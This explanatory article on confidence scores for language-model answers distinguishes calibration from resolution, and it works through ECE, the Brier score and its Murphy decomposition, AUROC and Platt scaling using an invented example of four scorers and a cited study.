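# Are Calibrated Confidence Scores Informative to Users? Calibration and Resolution

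## What is a confidence score, and what could it tell a user?

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, attached to an AI model's answer, that a reader can take as the chance that the answer is correct. Taken literally, a score of 0.90 means that nine out of ten answers with that score are right. Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones.

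A confidence score is meant to help a user decide whether to rely on each of a model's answers or check it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe the same choice for a firm. Acting on every answer lets every error through, while sending every answer to human reviewers limits the system to their speed. With a score, the firm can accept the answers above a chosen threshold and check the rest.

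Without prompting, people check AI answers inconsistently. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 56 per cent of employees said they had made mistakes at work by using AI without checking the facts. F-Secure, which sells security software, found in its *consumer ai survey april 2026* (2026) that 29.9 per cent of respondents check chatbot answers regularly, 34.6 per cent only sometimes, and 35.5 per cent rarely or never. People also seem to check slightly less when the output is polished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, a study of how people use its Claude models, found users 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations that produced a finished item such as a document or an app.

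Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) concluded that users can't tell reliable answers from unreliable ones by reading them. They then tested replies with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A", chosen to match the model's internal confidence. Such a phrase is a crude confidence score. A number can make finer distinctions, provided they reflect real differences in how reliable the answers are.

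### Right answers and the base rate

A confidence score is a claim about correctness, so it needs a definition of what counts as correct. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) use only questions with an objective answer, because a short story or an answer to "Do bananas or apples taste better?" can't be marked correct or incorrect.

Simple factual answers can also be hard to classify. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The study's software counted these as different answers, though most people would probably accept either.

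Alves and Vermeersch marked answers by rule. For questions about a given passage, an answer passed if it contained a reference answer without being much longer, or if its words overlapped closely enough with the reference. A simpler rule covered a small set of multiple-choice questions. Under these rules, a small Google model got 81 per cent right. Most of the passage questions had more than one acceptable reference answer. When Alves and Vermeersch allowed only one reference per question, the score for the same answers fell to 74 per cent.

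That percentage is the *base rate*, or average accuracy, which is the share of all the model's answers that are correct. It depends on how the answers are marked, as those two figures show, and on the questions. The same model was right only 65 per cent of the time on six other collections of questions. So "this model is right four times in five" describes its accuracy on particular questions under a particular marking scheme.

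A user who knows that a model gets 81 per cent of such questions right can already give the next answer an 81 per cent chance of being right. A confidence score is informative only if it adds something to this base rate.

### Where the numbers come from

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program can read these probabilities. If the question is multiple choice, the probability of the letter "B" can serve directly as the score for answer B. For a longer answer, the simplest method is to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* that length alone then lowers the score. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, and forty such tokens to about 0.13. The usual fix is to take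 the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N), which is 0.95 in both cases. The score also depends on which tokens are counted. In the replies that Alves and Vermeersch collected, only about a fifth of the tokens belonged to the answer itself, and the rest were formatting or a longer explanation.

Developers can also just ask the model for its confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues give the sample instruction "Answer the question and provide your confidence (0–100)", and a model might reply with the answer 42 and a confidence of 80. This works on any model that can follow the instruction, and it uses a few extra tokens. Some systems ask in a second step, showing a model the question and the finished answer and requesting a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and it may well be the same model that wrote the answer.

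Another kind of score comes from asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and calculating the fraction of responses that give the most common answer. In the example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, though nothing in the question accounted for the difference. Repeated sampling detects this kind of inconsistency but misses errors that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers and score 1.0.

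The remaining approach is to train a separate predictor on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch built one that uses the model's internal state at the end of an answer, a list of 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. They set the weights using about 75,000 marked answers. For models whose internal state isn't accessible, they trained other predictors on only the text of the passage, question and answer. *No Answer Needed* (2025) uses a predictor that takes the internal state before the model has written any answer. Because there is no answer yet to assess, its score estimates only how likely the model is to get the question right.

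*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts these methods by how much computation and what access to the model they need. A stated percentage needs only the model's text and hardly any extra computing. Agreement also needs only text, but ten samples take roughly ten times as much computing as one. Token probabilities and internal states take little computing to read, but many commercial services don't give access to them. A person typing into a chat window can do little more than ask for a percentage or ask the same question again. Any other score has to come from whoever runs the system.

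### Likely text and likely truth

It is easy to slide from "the model found this text probable" to "this answer is probably correct". There are two gaps between them.

The first distinction is between words and meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. Suppose a model would produce these three replies with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20. No single wording reaches one half, yet the model answers Paris 95 per cent of the time. A score based on the wording would make the answer look uncertain, although most of the uncertainty is about phrasing.

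Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. In one example, they asked a Llama 2 model which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. The wording of its replies varied, but they all gave the industrial sector. When they asked what a protein called stard10 does, one reply was that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it regulates a stage of cell division, and a third that it regulates the breakdown of fats. A measure based only on wording flags both questions as uncertain, while one based on meaning flags only the protein question.

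The second gap is between meaning and truth, and grouping can't close it. A model may give the same answer nearly every time, in whatever words, and be wrong because its training text was wrong. Token probabilities also reflect things that have little to do with facts. Yang and colleagues mention grammar, sentence structure, and the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Alves and Vermeersch state that nothing the model computes while generating an answer is the probability that the whole answer is correct. The problem is smaller with multiple-choice questions because a single token can stand for the entire answer. *No Answer Needed* notes that token probabilities often track a model's confidence on such questions.

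A stated percentage has the same problem. When a model writes "80", that is also generated text, and it might just be a number that tends to follow that kind of answer. Lin and colleagues warn that stated scores could match the facts on average and still be a poor guide to the model's internal state on a given question.

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the chance that an answer is right. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescale the probability of each reply so that, after trimming the extremes, the most probable reply in a batch scores 1 and the least probable scores 0. They call the result "confidence-like", which is fair, because the top reply in a batch can still be wrong. The only way to find out whether any of these scores can be read as a chance of being right is to mark many answers and compare the scores with how often the answers are right.

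### Four scorers for the same hundred answers

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and someone who knows the subject marks them. The answers fall into two groups of 50, with 45 right in group one and 25 right in group two. In total, 70 of the 100 answers are right, a base rate of 0.70. Four scorers, A to D, each attach confidence scores to these answers. The user sees the scores but doesn't know about the groups or the marks.

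| | Group one (45 of 50 right) | Group two (25 of 50 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Share actually right | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Scorer A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Scorer B | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Scorer C | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Scorer D | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Which of them would a user want?

A user would surely choose B if it were available. Its scores agree with the marks, and they identify the half of the answers that needs checking, which contains 25 of the 30 wrong ones. But B's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within group two, so a score of 0.50 there is only a reason to check the answer.

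D is the one to avoid. A user who trusts it will check the answers that were mostly fine and wave through the group where half are wrong. (Someone who had seen enough marked answers could learn to read D upside down, but a user with only the scores to go on has no way of knowing that.)

The harder choice is between A and C. A gives every answer a score of 0.70, and exactly 70 per cent of the answers are right, but a user with time to check only twenty might as well pick them at random. Yang and colleagues call a constant score "barely informative", and Alves and Vermeersch include one in their comparison as a baseline. C's scores are far too high, especially in group two, where answers scored at 0.80 are right only half the time. Yet its weaker answers do get lower scores. A user who ignored the exact figures and checked the lowest-scored answers first would therefore do just as well with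 C as with B, but a user who trusted the figures and decided that 0.80 was good enough would check nothing.

A user can ask whether confidence scores are calibrated and, separately, whether they have resolution. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so nine in ten answers scored 0.90 should be correct. Scores have resolution if they separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

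## What do calibration and resolution each measure?

Measuring either calibration or resolution requires a list of confidence scores, each paired with a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one.

### Average match, calibration and ECE

The least demanding test is whether the mean score equals the base rate. This is *average match*, which statisticians usually call calibration in the large. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, writes it as the mean prediction minus the mean outcome. A difference of zero passes the test, and a positive difference means the scores are too high on average.

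Scorer D from the running example passes. Its scores are 0.40 too low for the 50 answers that are mostly right and 0.40 too high for the other 50, so the errors cancel and the mean is exactly 0.70. A and B also pass, but C fails, with a mean of 0.895. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this property "global balance" and point out that a developer can enforce it with a constant correction and still have badly calibrated scores.

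*Calibration* asks for a match at every score level separately:

P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every p the model uses

The upright bar means "given that". A and B meet this condition, while C and D don't. Calibrated scores always have average match, because levels that match individually also match when averaged. The reverse doesn't hold, since D has average match but isn't calibrated.

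Real scores are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far off they are. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), take the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean score in bin|

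C is 0.09 too high on half the answers and 0.30 too high on the other half, so its ECE is 0.195. D's ECE is 0.40, and A's and B's are both 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 for C. The paper plots accuracy against confidence in a *reliability diagram*, where calibrated scores fall on the diagonal.

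ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 0 to 1, D's ECE would be 0, because a one-bin ECE only compares average confidence with overall accuracy. With very narrow bins, even perfectly calibrated scores will show some error, because each bin holds few answers. If a bin holds four answers scored 0.90, for example, its accuracy can be 0.75 or 1 but not 0.90. Yang and colleagues used 20 bins and also reported a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins.

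A more basic limitation, which no choice of bins fixes, is that this measure rates A and B as equally good, though only B's scores help a user find the wrong answers. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* makes the same point about calibration errors in general, which do not measure how well the predictions separate the cases.

### The Brier score

An older measure takes in both properties. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades over how to grade forecasts. One complaint was that forecasters could "play the system" by announcing something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a grade that removes the temptation. In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score s and the mark y:

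Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A score of 0.90 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.)

Suppose an answer's true chance of being right is q and its score is p. Hoessly calculates the expected squared error as p² − 2pq + q, which is lowest when p = q. A score 0.1 above or below q raises this error by 0.01. A measure is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected result, and *strictly proper* if reporting any other probability gives a worse one.

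Brier also published a check on 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecast probability was higher, but the percentages needed adjusting, so this forecaster was rather like scorer C. Brier added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are", and that it also mattered how often the forecaster used the extreme categories.

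### Murphy's decomposition, step by step

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. His derivation was long. The shorter one here uses an earlier result by another meteorologist, Frederick Sanders. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) presents both Sanders's result and Murphy's.

Suppose a model uses only a few distinct scores. At level k, it gives nₖ answers the score sₖ, and a share aₖ of them is right. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of all N answers that are right.

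Start with a single level. The error on each answer there is sₖ − yᵢ, which equals (sₖ − aₖ) + (aₖ − yᵢ). The left bracket is the same for every answer at this level. The right bracket averages to zero, because aₖ is the mean of the marks. So when we square the sum and average it over the level, the cross term disappears and two squares remain. The average of (aₖ − yᵢ)² is the variance of a set of ones and zeros, which is aₖ(1 − aₖ). This gives

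mean squared error at level k = (sₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

For C's lower group, for example, it is (0.80 − 0.50)² + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.34.

Next, average over the levels, with each weighted by its share of the answers:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − aₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

This is Sanders's two-part version from 1963. The sum on the left is the *reliability term*, which is similar to ECE but uses squared differences. The sum on the right measures how mixed right and wrong answers are among those with the same score.

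Murphy's version splits that right-hand sum again. The marks as a whole have variance b(1 − b). Like any variance, it divides into the variance within the levels and the variance between them:

b(1 − b) = Σ (nₖ/N) aₖ(1 − aₖ) + Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − b)²

Rearranging this and substituting it into Sanders's formula produces the decomposition:

**Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty**

- reliability term = Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − aₖ)²
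- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

*Uncertainty* depends only on the fraction of answers that are right, so no scorer can change it. In the running example it is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.

*Resolution* has a minus sign because more of it improves the score. It is zero if accuracy is the same at every confidence level. It can't exceed the uncertainty, and it equals the uncertainty only if the answers at each level are all right or all wrong. B's accuracy is 0.20 above the base rate in one group and 0.20 below it in the other, so its resolution is 0.20 squared, or 0.04, about a fifth of the possible 0.21.

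The score sₖ appears only in the reliability term. Resolution depends on which answers share a score, so it would stay the same if every 0.90 became 0.30, provided no other answers already had a score of 0.30.

The resolution of calibrated scores equals their variance. If sₖ = aₖ at every level, the mean score is b, and the resolution formula becomes Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − mean score)², which is the formula for variance. B's scores are 0.90 and 0.50, each 0.20 from their mean, so their variance and resolution are both 0.04. Yang and colleagues use this identity to justify using variance to measure how informative scores are.

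If scores aren't calibrated, their variance can understate or overstate their resolution. C's scores have a variance of 0.009 but a resolution of 0.04. A scorer that chose between 0.50 and 0.90 by coin toss would have a variance of about 0.04 but, apart from luck, no resolution.

### The four scorers compared

| | Mean score | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
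| Scorer A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Scorer B | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Scorer C | 0.895 | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.219 |
| Scorer D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

C separates the answers exactly as well as B does, but its Brier score is slightly worse than that of A, which doesn't separate them at all. This is because miscalibration adds 0.049 to C's score, while resolution subtracts only 0.04.

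Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* calculates these figures by subtraction. The reliability term is the drop in the Brier score when each confidence score is replaced with the accuracy observed at that level. The resolution is the Brier score of a scorer that always gives the base rate, minus the Brier score of the corrected scores. In the running example, correcting C or D produces scorer B, and the base-rate scorer is A. So C's reliability term is 0.219 − 0.17 = 0.049, D's is 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.16, and the resolution of B, C and D is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04.

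A Brier score reported alone doesn't separate calibration from resolution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics (2025)* lists it among the best-known calibration metrics, with "lower scores meaning that the model is well calibrated". Hoessly lists that reading as a common misconception, and the example shows why. A scorer that gave 0.95 and 0.55 where B gives 0.90 and 0.50 would always be 0.05 too high. Its Brier score would still be 0.1725, well below the 0.21 of A, which is perfectly calibrated.

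Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions is even riskier, because uncertainty changes with the base rate. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, uncertainty is only 0.09. Such a model could assign 0.90 to every answer and score much better than B without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

Yates gives a medical example in which one diagnostician has a Brier score of 0.13 and another has 0.23. The first has the lower, and so better, score, but only 10 per cent of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45 per cent of the second one's. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second, so only the second did better than quoting the base rate.

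Many methods produce scores, such as 0.8731, that occur only once. Each level then contains a single answer, which is either right or wrong, so the formula returns the maximum resolution even for random scores. Analysts avoid this by grouping similar scores into bins, as they do for ECE. But the three terms then describe the bin averages instead of the original scores, and, as Siegert explains, they no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score. A resolution figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins and the number of answers in each.

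### Other losses, and the older word "refinement"

The split isn't peculiar to squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives it for any strictly proper measure. Two ingredients are enough. Let e(q) be the expected loss on an answer whose chance of being right is q when its score is also q. Let d(p, q) be the extra expected loss from giving a score of p instead. Then

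expected loss = e(b) − average of d(b, aₖ) + average of d(sₖ, aₖ)

The terms, from left to right, are uncertainty, resolution and reliability. For the Brier score, e(q) = q(1 − q) and d(p, q) = (p − q)², and the formula becomes Murphy's.

Machine-learning researchers often use *log loss* instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A wrong answer given a confidence of 0.99 therefore has a loss of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. For log loss, e is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

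With log loss, uncertainty in the running example becomes 0.611 and the resolution of B, C and D becomes 0.102. The log loss is 0.611 for A, 0.509 for B, 0.693 for C and 0.949 for D. The order is the same as before, but C now trails A by much more and does about as badly as a scorer that puts 0.50 on everything. The five wrong answers that C scored at 0.99 account for a third of its total loss.

How far C falls behind depends on the measure, and with milder overconfidence C would have come out ahead of A. C's scores contain at least as much information as A's, because anyone holding them could reproduce A's by replacing every score with 0.70. Bröcker shows that, in general, scores with at least as much information have at least as much resolution, but their total may not be better because poor calibration can cancel the advantage.

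DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, express this ordering by information by calling one calibrated weather forecaster *at least as refined* as another if its forecasts, perhaps with added randomness, could be used to generate the other's. B is more refined than A because replacing B's scores with 0.70 gives A's, but B's scores can't be recovered from A's alone. The most refined forecaster announces only 0 or 1 and is always right. Some pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way because neither set of forecasts can be used to generate the other. A strictly proper measure ranks those pairs too, though different measures may rank them differently.

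Refinement also came to mean the right-hand sum in Sanders's formula. This sum equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B, C and D, and lower is better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) say it measures how good the sorting into bins is, and treat it as the part of the Brier score that shows expertise. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) interpret it as the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the scores.

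### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Scorer D has the same resolution as B, although a user who trusted it would check the wrong half of the answers. The formula squares the difference between accuracy and the base rate, so a difference of 0.20 adds the same amount whether the higher scores go with the better answers or the worse ones.

Yates gives an extreme example of this, in which a stock-market analyst forecasts the probability that the Dow Jones average will rise, in tenths. The forecast is an even multiple of 0.1 (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) whenever the market is going to rise, and an odd multiple otherwise. Readers who took the forecasts at face value would learn nothing from them, but the forecasts have perfect resolution.

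*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a measure that keeps the direction. The curve shows, for every threshold, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers score above it. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

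The running example has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With B's scores, the right answer scores higher in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, ties in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850, and scores lower in the remaining 125. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or 0.74. C puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.74. D reverses the order and gets 0.26. All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50.

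The two measures also differ in scale. Resolution can't exceed b(1 − b), so its ceiling is 0.0475 for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. AUROC can reach 1 at any base rate, as long as there is at least one answer of each kind. This makes AUROC easier to compare across models, but it doesn't measure calibration. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports AUROC, the Brier score and a smoothed ECE side by side.

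Yates preferred to keep direction inside the Brier score, with a different split:

Brier score = uncertainty + variance of scores + (mean score − base rate)² − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when higher scores go with right answers and negative when they go with wrong ones. It is 0.04 for B and −0.04 for D, which accounts for the whole difference between their Brier scores. The split also has a separate term for average match. This term is 0.038 for C, so most of C's problem is that its scores are too high overall. Yates called the covariance the heart of forecasting skill and complained that research concentrated on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important things.

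A user who plans to accept some answers and check the rest may care more about a particular cut-off than about all possible pairs. The *accuracy–coverage curve* is designed for this case. The user accepts answers in order of score, starting with the highest. *Coverage* is the share accepted so far, and the curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against it. The figures below assume that ties are broken at random.

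| | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage | At 80% coverage | At 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Scorers B and C | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Scorer D | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The 80 per cent column applies to a user who has time to check only twenty answers. With B or C, those twenty come from the weaker group and contain about ten errors. They contain about six with A and about two with D.

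Every curve ends at the base rate, because accepting everything gives the model's average accuracy. If the scores are informative, accuracy rises as coverage falls. A curve can be high just because the model is accurate. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but has useless scores gets a flat line at 0.95, which is above B's curve at every point.

### The same words for different things

Several of these terms have more than one meaning in the literature. Sanders used "resolution" for what is now usually called refinement, where lower is better, so Yates wrote "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution" to distinguish the two. "Reliability" can also confuse readers, because the reliability term is lower for more reliable forecasters and zero for a perfectly reliable one.

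"Sharpness" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. Bröcker mentions it as another name for the resolution term, and Berta and colleagues use it that way. Other forecasting researchers use it to mean the spread of the forecasts, regardless of the outcomes. The coin-tossing scorer is fairly sharp in this second sense, even though it has no resolution. The two quantities are equal when the scores are calibrated and Brier's squared error is the measure, which may be why the ambiguity has lasted.

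"Discrimination" usually refers to ranking, measured by AUROC, though some authors use it for Murphy's resolution term. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers use *metacognitive sensitivity* for the degree to which someone is more confident when right than when wrong. They distinguish it from *metacognitive bias*, a general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident. In those terms, C has the same sensitivity as B and a strong bias towards overconfidence.

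## How can a score be perfectly calibrated and carry no information?

The simplest way is to give every answer the base rate, as scorer A does. When every answer gets the same score, calibration requires only that the score equal the overall share of correct answers, so it doesn't have to depend on the question.

Even when every answer gets the same score, the errors can follow an obvious pattern. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) imagine a model whose answers all get 0.80. Four in five are right, so the ECE is zero. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours, and anyone who had noticed this could predict every mistake.

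### Platt scaling and the simple shift

Few developers would choose to publish a constant, but a standard repair can produce one. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt described in 1999, takes a set of marked answers and fits two numbers, a slope w and a constant c:

new score = σ(w × logit(s) + c)

Here logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Fitting finds the w and c that minimize log loss on the marked answers. With these values, the errors (new score minus mark) add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by logit(s).

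Suppose the old scores are unrelated to correctness. The share of right answers is then the same at every old score, so a slope of zero and c equal to the log-odds of the base rate meet both conditions. Every answer gets the base rate as its new score. In a real sample, the slope will be slightly off zero by chance, so the new scores will vary slightly around the base rate.

The same repair gives very different results for the scorers in the running example. The table includes the coin-tossing scorer, which assigns 0.50 or 0.90 at random.

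| Old scores | Slope w | Constant c | New scores, groups one and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Scorer B | 1 | 0 | 0.90 and 0.50 |
| Scorer C | 0.68 | −0.95 | 0.90 and 0.50 |
| Scorer D | −1 | 2.20 | 0.90 and 0.50 |

After Platt scaling, all four scorers have an ECE of zero. Three are now identical to scorer B, including D, whose inverted scores are reversed by the negative slope. The coin toss is now identical to scorer A. A developer who reported only the ECE would not show these differences.

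A cruder repair is to shift all the scores by the same amount so that their mean equals the base rate, but individual scores can still be miscalibrated. C's scores are 0.195 too high on average, and subtracting that gives 0.795 for group one and 0.605 for group two. The true rates are 0.90 and 0.50, so the ECE is still 0.105. The coin-tossing scorer already has a mean of about 0.70, so the shift barely changes its scores and its ECE stays at about 0.20.

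### Calibration without any knowledge

Calibrating a constant score requires knowing the base rate, which can change. If Alves and Vermeersch had given every answer a score of 0.81, the ECE would have been about 0.16 on the harder questions, where their model's accuracy fell to 65 per cent. Staying calibrated over a long and changing run of questions might therefore seem to require some understanding.

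Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to predict the weather. They treat forecasting as a game between a forecaster who tries to stay calibrated and an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster can't randomise, an opponent who knows the forecaster's method can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep the day dry otherwise, so the ECE is at least 0.5. But if the forecaster can pick each forecast partly at random, the gap between forecasts and observed frequencies can be made as small as one likes, for any sequence of weather.

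*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) sets out a short proof from 1995. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including the chance of rain it sets for each day, they could stay calibrated by announcing that chance, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. Over enough days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain would come close to the forecast. So there is a good reply to each strategy that Nature could use. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers games with finitely many moves, then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against all of them, including ones the forecaster knows nothing about.

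The proof also shows that, with N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. (Hart's measure is ECE with a separate bin for each forecast.) An error of 0.10 therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and an error of 0.01 at most a million. The cube comes from sampling error. If T days are spread evenly over N forecasts, each forecast covers T/N days, and the frequency of rain over those days will typically be off by about 1/√(T/N), which equals 1/N when T = N³. Hart reports that Foster and Vohra received many rejections saying that the result "cannot be true", and the paper came out seven years after the technical report.

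The same method could score a language model's answers without reading the questions or the answers, provided someone marked each answer before the next score was due. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes more generally that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Researchers usually calculate ECE on a fixed set of marked answers, where even this method is unnecessary, because giving every answer the same score, equal to the fraction marked correct, makes ECE zero.

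### Sorting and labelling

Foster and Hart show what a real expert has that these procedures lack, using the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Two of their forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A third separates rainy days from dry ones as well as the best forecaster does, but gives the wrong probabilities.

| Forecast for odd and even days | Reliability term | Refinement | Brier score |
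|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Foster and Hart divide forecasting into sorting the days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Calibration measures only how accurate the labels are. The forecaster who always announces 50 per cent puts rainy and dry days together in one bin, which is correctly labelled because it rains on half of them. The forecaster who alternates between 75 and 25 per cent separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly but labels both bins badly.

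Miscalibrated forecasts are easy to correct if someone keeps records. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. On day three, 75 per cent becomes 100 because the only earlier day with that forecast was rainy. On day four, 25 becomes 0 because the only earlier day with that forecast was dry, and from then on the corrected forecasts are perfect. If the original forecast is always 50 per cent, the method gives 100 per cent on day two, then 50, 67, 50 and 60, and gradually settles back at 50. The records show that rainy and dry days alternate, but the method can't use this pattern because it groups past days only by their forecast, which was the same every day.

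Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*, because the corrected forecasts beat the original forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration error. It works in the long run for any weather and any forecaster. Since anyone can correct the stated probabilities afterwards, they recommend testing experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that people who choose the best action for each calibrated forecast have no regret, in the technical sense that no other fixed response to each forecast would have served them better. This guarantee is useful, but a calibrated constant score also provides it. Scorer A gives all 100 answers a score of 0.70, so a user who accepts any answer with at least a 0.60 chance of being right accepts them all, including the 30 wrong ones. This user can truthfully say afterwards that accepting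 was the best response to a score of 0.70.

### A measured case

A real score in Alves and Vermeersch's November 2026 study is nearly constant. They compared several ways of scoring 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. Gemma itself produces the self-stated and judge's scores, and the trained predictor reads Gemma's internal state. Laya is a different open model, built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability.

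| Score | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Self-stated | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Trained predictor | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

Ranking the scores in this table by ECE puts the constant first and the trained predictor last, and ranking them by resolution reverses the order. With a base rate of 0.81, resolution can't exceed about 0.154. The trained predictor reaches about two fifths of that maximum, and the self-stated score reaches less than a tenth.

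The self-stated score has a low ECE because it hardly varies. Across more than ten thousand answers it took just eight different values, most of them close to the base rate. A user who accepted every answer scored at 0.5 or above would have accepted 91 per cent of the wrong ones. Laya's scores, by contrast, are spread over a continuous range and follow the observed accuracy closely. Its reliability term, 0.005, is the lowest of any method apart from the constant, but its resolution is less than half the trained predictor's. A score can therefore vary and be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones very well.

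The trained predictor's poor ECE comes from how it was trained. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones three to one in the training data, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each right answer about a third of the weight. This divides the predicted odds by about three. An answer with a 0.75 chance of being right, or odds of three to one, would therefore get a score of about 0.50. The marking was also stricter in training, where nearly every question had only one reference answer.

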